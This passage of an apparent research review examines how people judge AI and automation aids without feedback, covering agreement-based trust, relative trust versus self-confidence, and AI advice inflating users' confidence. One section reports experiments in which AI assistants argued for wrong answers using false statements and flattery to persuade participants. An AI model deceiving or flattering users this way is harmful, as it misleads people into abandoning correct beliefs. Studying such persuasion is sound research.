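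Participants may have relied on a single accuracy figure instead of their agreement with the model, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Everyone in the second experiment learned the model's accuracy, so the only comparison is with the first experiment. The agreement rates in the second experiment were also closer together, 30 percentage points apart instead of 60, and in the first experiment only the two extremes differed significantly. If the effect of agreement is proportional to the gap between the rates, the second experiment had about a three in four chance of detecting it on one measure and less than an even chance on the other.

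The effect of earlier agreement on switching depended on the model's accuracy (*p* = 0.029). Earlier agreement made little difference when the model had been 50% accurate. When it had been 80% accurate, people seemed to switch less often to a model that had agreed with them more, although this difference was not significant by itself (*p* = 0.17). Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate began to doubt themselves.

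The agreement formula supports their suggestion. Someone who knows the aid's accuracy *b* and the agreement rate *A* can solve for her own accuracy:

*a* = (*A* + *b* − 1) / (2*b* − 1).

If the model is 80% accurate and agreed with a participant half the time, the formula puts her own accuracy at 50%, so she should follow the model. If it agreed with her 80% of the time, the formula puts her accuracy at 100%, so she should follow her own judgment. If the model is only 50% accurate, the formula's denominator is zero, and agreement gives no information about her accuracy. More agreement should therefore reduce reliance on the accurate model and have no effect on reliance on the poor one, which is roughly what happened. However, people still rated the accurate model as more competent and reliable when it had agreed with them more.

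*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a training method that uses an aid of known accuracy in this way. Participants judged whether images showed blast cells, an immature type of cell, and saw the true answer after each of the first 100 judgments. The researchers then replaced the true answers with an AI's predictions and told participants that the AI was about 94% accurate on similar images. If their errors were independent, a person who is right 70% of the time would agree with such an AI on about 68% of images, so her agreement rate would give her nearly the same information about her accuracy as real feedback.

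Lu and Yin told participants nothing about their own accuracy. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, ran three experiments in which people learned the aid's accuracy and also received training and summary feedback on their own performance. Being able to compare their own performance with the aid's encouraged people to rely on the aid selectively.

An aid can be better than the user on some kinds of case and worse on others, so feedback on each case would allow further improvement. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) tested a program that learns from past outcomes when to trust the user and when to trust the aid. On three existing datasets, including the one from this second experiment, the program earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original decisions. However, it needs feedback about past outcomes, which the participants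 never saw.

### Confident agreements and confident disagreements

Only the third experiment varied people's confidence separately from agreement. In the 12 early cases, the model agreed with the usual answer on eight and disagreed on four. Two of the agreements were always on high-confidence cases, while the other six were on high-confidence cases in some groups and low-confidence cases in others. The researchers varied the four disagreements in the same way, which again made four groups. They gave no feedback.

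Lu and Yin predicted that people would rely more on a model that agreed with their confident answers and less on one that contradicted them. Both predictions make sense if reliance depends only on trust in the model, but the first no longer holds if reliance depends on the user's trust in the model relative to her trust in herself. Under the averaged-credit rule, a model that agrees with an answer held at confidence *c* receives a credit of *c*, but the user's estimate of her own accuracy on that case is also *c*, so agreement leaves the comparison between them unchanged. A disagreement gives the model 1 − *c* and the user *c*, which shifts the comparison further against the model the more confident she is.

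The following figures assume that people are 90% sure on high-confidence cases and 60% sure on low-confidence ones.

| Six of the agreements | Disagreements | Trust in model | Self-trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident | confident | 0.63 | 0.90 | −0.27 |
| confident | unsure | 0.73 | 0.80 | −0.07 |
| unsure | confident | 0.48 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| unsure | unsure | 0.58 | 0.65 | −0.07 |

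After the 12 cases, participants guessed the model's accuracy and their own, and the guesses moved in the directions the table shows. People who were unsure in most of the cases where they agreed with the model gave lower estimates for both the model and themselves. Those who were unsure when they disagreed with it rated the model higher and themselves lower. Across the groups, the gap between the two guesses followed the same pattern as people's reliance on the model in the last ten cases. This is some of the best evidence that people use their confidence to judge both themselves and an aid, and that they act on the comparison.

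The reliance results fit the rule only in part. As relative trust predicts, people did not reliably depend more on the model when their agreements had been confident. Confident disagreements reduced reliance only among people whose agreements had also been confident (*p* = 0.005 and 0.002 on the two measures). They made no significant difference among people whose agreements had mostly been unsure, although both this rule and the likelihood rule predict that they should matter just as much. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel a task is beyond their ability may not be alarmed when a model contradicts the few answers they are sure of.

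One reason for caution about the experiment is that the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, with averages ranging from 6.6 to 8.3 of the 12 cases. To remove this difference, the researchers analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on eight cases or fewer. This equalized agreement, but excluding people based on their answers can undo the benefits of random assignment. The groups also saw different dates. The reported effect sizes for confident disagreement, 0.28 and 0.27, are too small to give such low *p* values in groups of about 77 people, so either the effect sizes or the *p* values are probably misreported.

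### Varying accuracy while agreement stays the same

Jones and colleagues reversed the design of Lu and Yin's first experiment. Their AI assistants differed in accuracy but agreed with participants equally often. The assistants could also argue for their answers in conversations of up to five minutes.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. One question was when a jar of sourdough starter would be half full if it doubled in size every day and was full on day 10 (the answer is day 9, not day 5). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In the first four conversations, a helpful advisor was always right, an unhelpful one was always wrong, and a mixed one was right twice. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer.

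| Experiment | People giving final answers | Feedback | Advisor | Fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | yes | GPT-4.5 | one they were unsure of |
| 2 | 128 students | no | GPT-4.5 | one they were unsure of |
| 3 | 420 students | for about half | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a bare hint | their surest right answer |
| 4 | 263 adults | yes | GPT-5 or another participant | one they were sure of, right or wrong |

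In the first two experiments, a good record made the assistant more persuasive only when students received feedback. With feedback, the mixed assistant persuaded 80% of students, a rate between those of the helpful and unhelpful assistants. It persuaded 88% without feedback, about the same as the other two.

The third experiment was a harder test because the assistant had to talk students out of a right answer they were, on average, 95% sure of. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a single line such as "The correct answer is: A". The table shows how many changed to the wrong answer.

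| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant was slightly more persuasive in conversation than the helpful one, but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). With about 49 students in each group, the true difference could range from a 30-point advantage for the unhelpful assistant to a 10-point advantage for the helpful one. The data therefore rule out an effect of good advice close to the 46 points seen with feedback, but they don't rule out a small effect.

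### Whether this refutes confidence-weighted agreement

Confidence-weighted agreement could not have distinguished the assistants in any of the four experiments, because half of the answers discussed in the first four conversations were confident mistakes. The first and second experiments used the same selection of questions. In the third, Jones and colleagues set aside the student's surest right answer for the fifth conversation, then used the next two surest right answers and the two surest wrong ones for the first four. In the fourth, they took the three surest right and three surest wrong answers, dropped one at random, and used two of each for the first four conversations.

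| Assistant | Agrees with confident right answers | Agrees with confident wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Mixed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Unhelpful | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

If a student is equally sure of all four answers, every assistant gets an average credit of 0.5. If she is surer of her right answers than her wrong ones, the helpful assistant's average credit exceeds the unhelpful one's by the difference in her average confidence. For example, if she is 97% sure of the right answers and 94% sure of the wrong ones, the credits differ by 0.03. People who followed the rule perfectly would therefore have shown almost no preference between the assistants, as these students did. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design could have prevented participants from learning from confident agreement.

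A fairer selection of questions would not have helped much. The researchers wanted questions that people often get wrong, and in a preliminary study 90 students answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence was also a poor guide. In the main experiments, participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. An assistant that was always right would have agreed with 55% of those answers, and one that was always wrong would have agreed with 45%. A student who judged by agreement alone would need about 270 conversations to have a 95% chance of telling which assistant she had.

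The experiments by Lu and Yin and by Jones and colleagues are consistent with people judging an aid by comparing its answers with their own. People relied more on a model that agreed with them more often, even when its accuracy was held constant. Without feedback, they did not rely more on a more accurate model if the level of agreement was the same. Neither result shows that people weight agreement by their confidence. A direct test of this with AI assistants would need questions on which confident people are usually right, so that a good assistant would agree with their confident answers more often than a bad one.

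People often ask AI assistants about subjects on which they hold confident misconceptions, and on those subjects their own confidence cannot replace feedback. Contradictions or implausible arguments could also have helped the students, but the unhelpful assistant was no less persuasive by the fifth conversation.

One result counts against the rule, at least in its simplest form. Before the first four conversations, the students in the second experiment were on average 93% sure of their answers. On the scale used, 0% meant a pure guess, so 93% corresponds to about a 96% chance of being right. The assistant contradicted two of those four answers. For a student who took her own confidence at face value, the odds that the assistant was 90% accurate rather than 50% accurate should have fallen by about 80%. Yet students were no harder to persuade as the conversations went on.

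### What conversation adds

Students could keep trusting an assistant that disagreed with them if the conversations convinced them they were wrong. Confidence-weighted agreement requires students to have an independent answer, but a persuasive assistant can lead them to adopt its answer instead. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, the helpful assistant persuaded students in 83% of disagreements and the unhelpful one in 53%. Assuming students kept their answers whenever the assistant agreed, they ended up agreeing with the helpful assistant in about 3.7 of the four conversations and with the unhelpful one in about 3.1. Someone who judged the assistants against her revised answers would therefore think well of both.

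That would also explain why students' opinions were slightly better informed than their behaviour. They rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the helpful one 3.0 and the mixed and unhelpful ones 4.0. In the third experiment, however, students without feedback did not rate the two assistants reliably differently on this question, though they found the unhelpful one more deceptive.

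Conversation can also make confidence a less reliable measure of accuracy. In the first experiment, students' average confidence in their answer to the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* also found that AI advice raised people's self-confidence.

In that 2025 experiment, the researchers assigned the advice at random, so the advice itself must have caused the rise. Agreement may have a similar effect. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on using AI for self-diagnosis, cites earlier work in which people became more certain when an AI's advice matched their first judgment.

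The hints in the third experiment help separate the effect of being argued with from that of just seeing an answer. Without feedback, hints changed the minds of 16% to 19% of students and conversations changed the minds of 38% to 48%, so conversation made the assistant far more persuasive whatever its record. Conversation did not clearly help students learn which assistant was better. When students received feedback, a good record made both hints and conversations more persuasive, and the increase was not significantly larger for conversations.

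An argument can also help students recognize a wrong answer, which a hint cannot. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant argued against their answers, students without feedback accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. With hints, they accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones. Detecting some falsehoods in conversation did not make students warier of the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

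This ability to resist false arguments depended on confidence. The researchers pooled first and last conversations, using only those in which the assistant's record did not determine whether it was now arguing for the truth. Among people who had started with the right answer, their model predicts that the assistant would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who had started with the wrong answer, the figures are 83% and 77%. Of two people who are equally confident before a conversation, the one who is right will therefore tend to hold out better. How well a user's answer holds up against an argument might give her evidence about her accuracy beyond her first confidence rating.

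The assistants' style may have weakened that signal. They made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer. Flattery in the assistant's first message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of persuading someone, but it was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. Flattery was also not essential to persuasion, since in the fourth experiment GPT-5 flattered people much less than GPT-4.5 had, yet won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had a track record.

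Human advisors won only 50% of those first disagreements. By the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. Everyone in this experiment received feedback, so people could see the human advisors' good records just as easily as GPT-5's. Jones and colleagues think poor explanations made the human advisors less persuasive. They had to defend answers they often did not understand, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they were arguing for the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. People apparently judge an advisor partly by how well it explains itself, which is a poor guide to accuracy when the advisor can explain a wrong answer fluently.

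Giving users material to check an answer is another partial substitute for feedback. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, asked 95 people to judge ten answers from a question-answering program, of which seven were right. Some people saw only the passage the program had used, which lacked a fact they needed. For instance, to check which non-Swedish actress had appeared in a film, they had to already know that one of its stars was Swedish. They agreed with 89% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the missing fact, people agreed with the same share of the right answers but only 47% of the wrong ones.

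The extra information did not make participants' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. They became more confident in both their right and wrong judgments, though neither increase was significant at the stricter threshold Goyal and colleagues had set to allow for multiple tests. Participants also saw the program's answer before giving their own, so they could not have judged the program by how often it independently agreed with them.

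### When there is no right answer

Some questions people ask AI assistants have no correct answer, so feedback on accuracy is impossible. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and gave each person three AI advisors. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons that matched those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

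The third advisor was the most popular choice when people decided whom to ask for advice, which would not be expected if people simply preferred agreement. It received 40% of choices, eight points more than the advisor that matched both their reasons and their decision. When Park and colleagues asked people to choose an advisor for new tasks, which included drafting a message and acting on the person's behalf, the choice between those two advisors shifted by about 13 points towards the one that matched on both. If the advisor was going to act for them, 38% of people refused to have one, compared with 12% who would not consult one.

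These choices suggest that users of an assistant that explains itself can look for agreement in its reasons as well as its answers. On a factual question, this could protect a user from trusting an assistant that reached her answer by bad reasoning. It could also make her trust one that shares her misconceptions, because its reasons would sound right to her. However, the choices don't show how people estimate accuracy, and the researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire without measuring confidence in it.

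## Studies of operators choosing between automation and manual control

Recognising that an aid is more accurate than she is helps a user only if she then relies on it. Lu and Yin's participants seemed to base their reliance on the difference between how accurate they thought the model was and how accurate they thought they were. The idea that reliance follows relative trust comes from earlier research on operators of industrial equipment, who can either leave it to an automatic controller or take over themselves. Most of these operators could see the results, so their behaviour shows whether people act on a comparison between the automation and themselves, but provides little evidence of whether they can make that comparison without feedback.

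### The pasteurization plant

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could use the plant's three automatic controllers or replace them with manual control, and faults sometimes disturbed the plant. After each trial, the operators rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. They could see how well they were doing by watching the plant, so nobody had to tell them.

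Trust changed slowly, and the effect of a single fault was spread over several trials. In the second experiment, Lee fitted a time-series model to the operators' use of automation. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the version that Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray published in 1994:

automation use now = *φ* × (use last time) + *A*₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + *A*₂ × (individual bias) + noise.

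The model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in automation use, and it held up in a third experiment with different faults. It goes back only one trial. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports that Lee and Moray tried including earlier trials but that these did not improve the fit.

These percentages are often the main evidence for relative trust, but they describe the whole equation, which also includes past use and individual bias. Past use alone could explain much of the variance. If an operator runs each trial either entirely by hand or entirely on automatic, and switches after one trial in ten, her last choice would explain 64% of the variance in her next one, even if she switched at random.

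Another result suggests that operators give up manual control less readily than automatic control. In Lee and Moray (1992), *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, operators took over when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances impaired their manual control, very few switched to automatic control. The rest continued manually, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort does not explain the difference. Either the operators remained confident in their manual control despite its failures, or their confidence fell and they did not act on it.

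### From trust to a decision to switch

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a model of how such decisions develop. It works in repeated steps:

1. The operator has one belief about how capable the automation is and another about her own manual control. If she can currently observe a capability, her belief moves part of the way towards its true value. If she can't, her belief drifts back towards what she thought at the start.
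2. Trust moves part of the way towards her belief about the automation, and self-confidence moves towards her belief about herself. Random noise affects both.
3. Her preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence.
4. If the preference rises above a threshold *θ*, she uses the automation. If it falls below −*θ*, she takes manual control. Anywhere in between, she carries on as before.
5. Her choice determines what she can observe next.

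In symbols, with *s* for the speed of adjustment, the second step for trust is

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × belief about the automation + noise.

Suppose an operator's trust in the automation and her belief about it are both 0.9, her self-confidence is 0.5, and the automation then fails completely. In one of the conditions Gao and Lee modelled, beliefs and trust each cover half the remaining distance at every step, and the threshold is 0.27. Without noise, her trust would fall to 0.68, 0.45, 0.28 and 0.17. She would take over only after the fourth step, even though she already trusted the automation less than herself by the third.

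Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a later version of the pasteurization plant in four-minute trials. All of them could see the plant on the screen, while some also heard sounds that reflected its state and others heard uninformative noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how reliance was distributed across operators and trials. Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for a good fit, so these figures overstate how well the model would predict new data.

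Much of the model's fit depended on the threshold. People nearly always spent a whole trial in one mode, which a model without a threshold cannot reproduce. In the condition that the full model fitted best, removing the threshold reduced the fit from 79% to 6%. Making trust respond immediately to beliefs, with no inertia of its own, reduced it only to 77%. The model calculated trust and self-confidence from the timing of the faults, not from people's ratings, so its success shows that operators responded to the relative capability of the two modes when they could see it. It is less certain that they did so by comparing their feelings of trust and self-confidence, although the model's values mostly followed the ratings, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90 for trust and between 0.47 and 0.86 for self-confidence.

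### What an operator stops learning

The fifth step can keep an operator from correcting a bad choice. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe all the time from automation they can observe only while using it. An air traffic controller can see what the radar shows even when she ignores it, but someone who sorts photocopies by hand learns nothing about the automatic sorter.

Suppose the automation in the example is repaired and returns to a capability of 0.9, while the operator's manual capability stays at 0.5. If she can see it working, she will switch back to it after five steps. If she can't, her belief can only drift towards its starting value. If it drifts by 2% of the remaining distance per step, a rate Gao and Lee consider, she will switch back after 94 steps. She would do the same if nobody had repaired the automation, because in the model her distrust fades without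 her learning anything.

Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain why trust recovered quickly after faults in some experiments and not in others. Their data do not test the idea for automation, because every trial began in automatic mode and they treated the automation as always observable, but manual control as observable only when operators were using it.

A decision aid that displays its answer on every case resembles the radar. But a user without feedback also needs her own answer to compare with the aid's, so she stops learning about the aid when she switches it off or accepts its answers without first judging the case herself. An operator with feedback can learn about either automation or manual control, whichever she is using, while a user without feedback has to both judge the case and see the aid's answer on at least a sample of cases. The aid saves her no effort on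 those cases.

### An alarm system better or worse than its user

Williams and colleagues cite an experiment, published in 2019 by researchers in Berlin and Tel Aviv, in which people used an aid they trusted less than themselves. It is especially relevant here because the researchers varied feedback. Eighty students acted as quality inspectors, using the length of vertical bars in pictures to decide whether to pass a product or sort it out. Half the products were faulty. One second after each picture appeared, an alarm system showed a green "Pass" or a red "Sort out". The system was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the others.

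All the students first practised alone for 60 trials with feedback, then did another 60 alone without it and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. They then did 80 practice trials with the alarm system, again with feedback, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. In the final 200 trials with the system, half the students learned after each decision whether they had been right. The group "without feedback" had already received feedback on 140 trials, so the experiment shows the effect of stopping feedback rather than of never giving it.

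The researchers measured performance by *d*′, which describes how well someone tells faulty products from intact ones, regardless of any bias towards one answer. Working alone, the students averaged 1.79, equivalent to about 81% correct for someone without such a bias. The table converts the other results in the same way.

| Alarm system | System alone | Student and system, feedback | Student and system, no feedback |
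|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the students | 2.6 (90%) | 2.48 (89%) | 2.00 (84%) |
| Worse than the students | 1.05 (70%) | 1.61 (79%) | 1.60 (79%) |

Students with the better system did almost as well as the system itself when they received feedback, but without feedback they did not do significantly better than students working alone. Students with the worse system did worse than unaided students with or without feedback, so feedback did not teach them to ignore the system.

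Students' confidence in their own decisions averaged 3.48, and their trust in the better system averaged 3.35. The difference was not significant, although the system was clearly more accurate. The similar averages suggest, but do not establish, that students were overconfident or trusted the system too little, which could explain why they underused it. The two ratings came from different questions on scales with no fixed meaning, so a student who gives both herself and the system a 3 out of 5 is not saying that they are equally accurate. Trust in the worse system averaged 2.53, well below students' confidence in themselves, yet they still followed it to some extent.

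Feedback changed students' behaviour but had no significant effect on their trust in the systems. By the end, they rated their trust in the better system at 3.33 and in the worse one at 2.25. According to the published abstract, feedback increased trust, but the results do not support this. Confidence was higher with feedback, but by then students were rating decisions they had made with the system's help, so the ratings no longer measured their trust in themselves.

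The researchers also correlated students' earlier ratings with their later behaviour. Confidence did not predict how far students followed the system or how well they performed. Trust correlated with performance (0.32) and with following green "Pass" signals (0.31), but not with following red signals. They conclude that trust, but not confidence, predicts behaviour, which contradicts the relative trust account.

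Both parts of that conclusion are uncertain. The trust correlations pool students who used different systems, and those with the better system trusted it more, followed it more and performed better. These group differences alone would produce correlations of about 0.29 and 0.32, even if trust did not predict which students with the same system would follow it. With 80 people, the researchers had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.2 for confidence. They also tested trust and confidence separately, although the theory is that reliance depends on the difference between them.

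### Choosing or combining

The researchers suggest instead that students treated the task as teamwork. People given an aid may feel they ought to use it, even if it is poor. They may also feel that the task is still theirs and that they ought to contribute, even if the aid is better. Because nobody has clear responsibility, they mix their own answers with the aid's and do worse than the better of the two would alone. The researchers compare this with an earlier study of human advice, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice from novices, and novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice from anyone.

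The results fit this explanation fairly well. If students took the system's answer on some trials and used their own judgment on the rest, they would have needed to follow the worse system on about 22% of trials to reach the accuracy in the table. They would have needed to follow the better system on about 31% of trials without feedback and 91% with it. The teamwork explanation does not easily account for the 91%, because students who wanted to contribute would have given up almost all of their contribution once they could see the results. The researchers did not vary responsibility or ask students about it, so the explanation remains a suggestion.

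A student can reasonably use an aid that is less accurate than she is, because even a 70% accurate system adds information if its errors are independent of hers. An ideal student would follow it when the bars were hard to judge and overrule it when they were clear. She would get about 84% right, compared with 81% alone. With the better system she would get 92%, compared with the system's own 90%. Both gains depend on her confidence in each answer, so the relative trust account, which compares only overall averages, would miss them. The students' mistake was to combine the answers badly, for instance by following the worse system when they had good reason to be sure.

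People also combine answers when they have plenty of feedback. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportion of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's estimate and could then revise their own. They learned the true proportion after every trial. The most common strategy was to move a constant share of the way towards the machine's estimate, however far it was from their own. A yes-or-no decision has no midpoint, so people who want to give some weight to both their own answer and the machine's may alternate between them.

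### When trust and self-confidence rise together

Williams and colleagues tested relative trust on far more people, analysing data from 340 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who used a mouse to steer a penguin past six obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", and after each round they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. The assistant only made the penguin more or less responsive to the mouse, which helped some players and hindered others. Players could again see outcomes, in this case their collisions.

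Williams and colleagues found that the difference between a player's trust and self-confidence ratings poorly predicted whether the player would use the assistant. The area under the curve was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen round with the assistant gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen round without it.

Williams and colleagues' own model reached 0.72. It assumes that each player is in one of four hidden states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence, and moves between them as performance changes. A player's self-confidence affects how her trust changes, and vice versa. For example, when players low in both did worse, they were very likely to move to high trust while their self-confidence stayed low. Williams and colleagues think these players blamed themselves and not the assistant.

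| Hidden state | Chance of using the assistant | Prediction from relative trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust, high self-confidence | 10% | lowest |
| Low trust, low self-confidence | 51% | intermediate |
| High trust, high self-confidence | 89% | intermediate |
| High trust, low self-confidence | about 50% | highest |

The last row conflicts most with the theory of relative trust, which predicts that players who trust the assistant and doubt themselves will use it most. But the model infers trust partly from whether players used the assistant, and its estimate does not always match the trust they reported. Players who reported high trust used the assistant often. Among those who reported low trust, players with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistant than players with high self-confidence, as the theory predicts.

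The comparison between 0.58 and 0.72 is also uneven. The hidden-state model has 152 adjustable parameters and can use a player's earlier choices, whereas the other prediction uses only the difference in ratings. A fairer test would have let the relative-trust prediction use earlier choices and adjustable parameters too. The 0.58 still suggests that the difference alone explains little. This is compatible with the high percentages in the pasteurization experiments, because Lee and Moray's equation also included past use and individual bias.

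One reason may be that players who were more confident in themselves also trusted the assistant more. After Williams and colleagues controlled for performance and use of the assistant, ten more points of self-confidence was associated with about 3.4 more points of trust. Subtracting one rating from the other therefore removes much of what they have in common, including any general feeling that the game is going well. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Trust was about 29 points higher after rounds in which players had used the assistant, and using it may have caused part of that difference.

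Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, is more favourable to relative trust, the difference between trust and self-confidence. In a warehouse management task, people used automation more when they had higher trust and lower self-confidence. Making the task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of automation, as one would expect if difficulty matters only when it makes people doubt themselves. In a second experiment, in which people identified hostile ships, automation use was also linked to relative trust, but participants rated their trust and self-confidence only at the end, when they already knew how much they had used the automation. In a third, perceived workload mattered too. Patton's abstract does not mention feedback, so these results cannot settle whether comparing trust with self-confidence works without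 feedback.

### Automation whose reliability changes

If people act on relative trust, their trust has to change with the aid's reliability. In the 2024 study *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in a display with the help of automated recommendations. Over 300 trials, the accuracy of the recommendations rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust fell in both groups, but in a second experiment it rose when accuracy improved from 70% to 100%.

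These people received a recommendation throughout, so the improvement was not hidden from them in the way Gao and Lee describe. They may have expected too much at first and then given old trials as much weight as new ones. If accuracy rose steadily from 50% to 100%, its average over all trials would be only about 63% at the halfway point and 75% at the end. Someone who had expected 85% and judged the aid by this average would lower her estimate even as the aid became perfect. If accuracy started at 70% instead, the average would reach 85% by the end. Giving less weight to old results, as van Maanen and colleagues' program does, would reduce the problem.

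Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the aid's reliability affected trust more as people's self-confidence increased. Relative trust does not predict this, but learning from agreement does, provided that self-confidence reflects real accuracy. If there are two possible answers and the aid improves from 50% to 100% accuracy, its agreement with a 90% accurate user rises from 50% to 90%. Its agreement with a 60% accurate user rises only from 50% to 60%, which the user could easily miss. It is unclear from the study's summary whether participants learned the right answers. If they did, they could have tracked the aid's accuracy directly, and confident people may have been paying more attention.

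Two other studies examined feedback while the automation's reliability changed. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, compared feedback on the automation with feedback on the operator, using two groups of ten people. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examined how performance feedback affects ratings of trust and self-confidence. The two kinds of feedback are equivalent in one common situation, when a case has two possible answers and the user has seen both her own and the aid's. If she learns whether she was right, she also knows whether the aid was. An overall score is less informative. A user who learns only that she was right on 80% of cases must still use her agreement with the aid to estimate its accuracy.

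## Studies of how an aid changes its user's self-confidence, and of attempts to correct it

A user can judge an aid by her own confidence only if the aid has not already shaped that confidence. This is doubtful once she has worked with the aid for a while and seen its answers, explanations and confidence ratings. These may make her more confident without making her more accurate.

### Confidence that comes from the advice

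*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports that randomly assigned AI advice increased self-confidence, but the advice seems to have made unsure people surer without raising confidence on average. The 300 participants planned four events, such as a camping trip, and rated their confidence in their planning before and after each one. About half of them saw a plan by OpenAI's GPT-4 for the second and third events. Among people who started with average confidence, later ratings did not differ between the groups (*p* = 0.999). The reported gain comes from an interaction (*p* = 0.042) in which later ratings depended less on earlier ones for people who received advice. Advice recipients who started one standard deviation below average finished about 0.11 standard deviations higher than equally confident people working alone, and those who started one standard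 deviation above average finished about 0.11 lower.

Accuracy rose on one measure but not on another. People with AI advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people without it. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan, and people who saw these plans included only 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people working alone. People's self-confidence afterwards was not significantly related to how complete their plans were.

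Confidence rises much more when people rate answers they have taken from an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. The AI model in their experiments almost always got these questions wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, half could ask for AI advice. When no money was at stake, this half had an average confidence of 75.9, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI, but got only 10% of answers right, compared with 28%. When people gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, average confidence was still 73.5 with the AI and 37.7 without it.

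These ratings describe the final answer, so they don't show that people thought better of their own knowledge of films. But a user who averaged her final ratings to estimate her own accuracy would be counting the AI's apparent certainty as her own. Access to the AI also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when the advice appeared unrequested (1% of answers, against 35% without AI). She could learn almost nothing about an aid from those questions, because she had no view of her own to compare with its answer, yet once she has seen the AI's advice they can look like confident agreements.

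An aid's explanation can raise its user's confidence even when its answer does not. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles with a missing panel. The students answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, while their confidence hardly changed (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). The explanation raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy (49% at the end).

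### Drifting towards the confidence an AI displays

If a user records her confidence before seeing advice on a case, that advice can't affect her rating, but her confidence may still change from one case to the next. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 people who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. When working with the AI, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of cases and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants working alone were right on about 64%.

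People's average confidence moved closer to 80.4% once they worked with the AI. Among those who never learned the right answers, it was still 0.41 standard deviations closer after the AI was gone than in the first stage. Among those who saw the right answer after every case, the remaining shift was smaller (0.18) and not significant. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised participants, worked with them as an equal or made the decisions while they watched.

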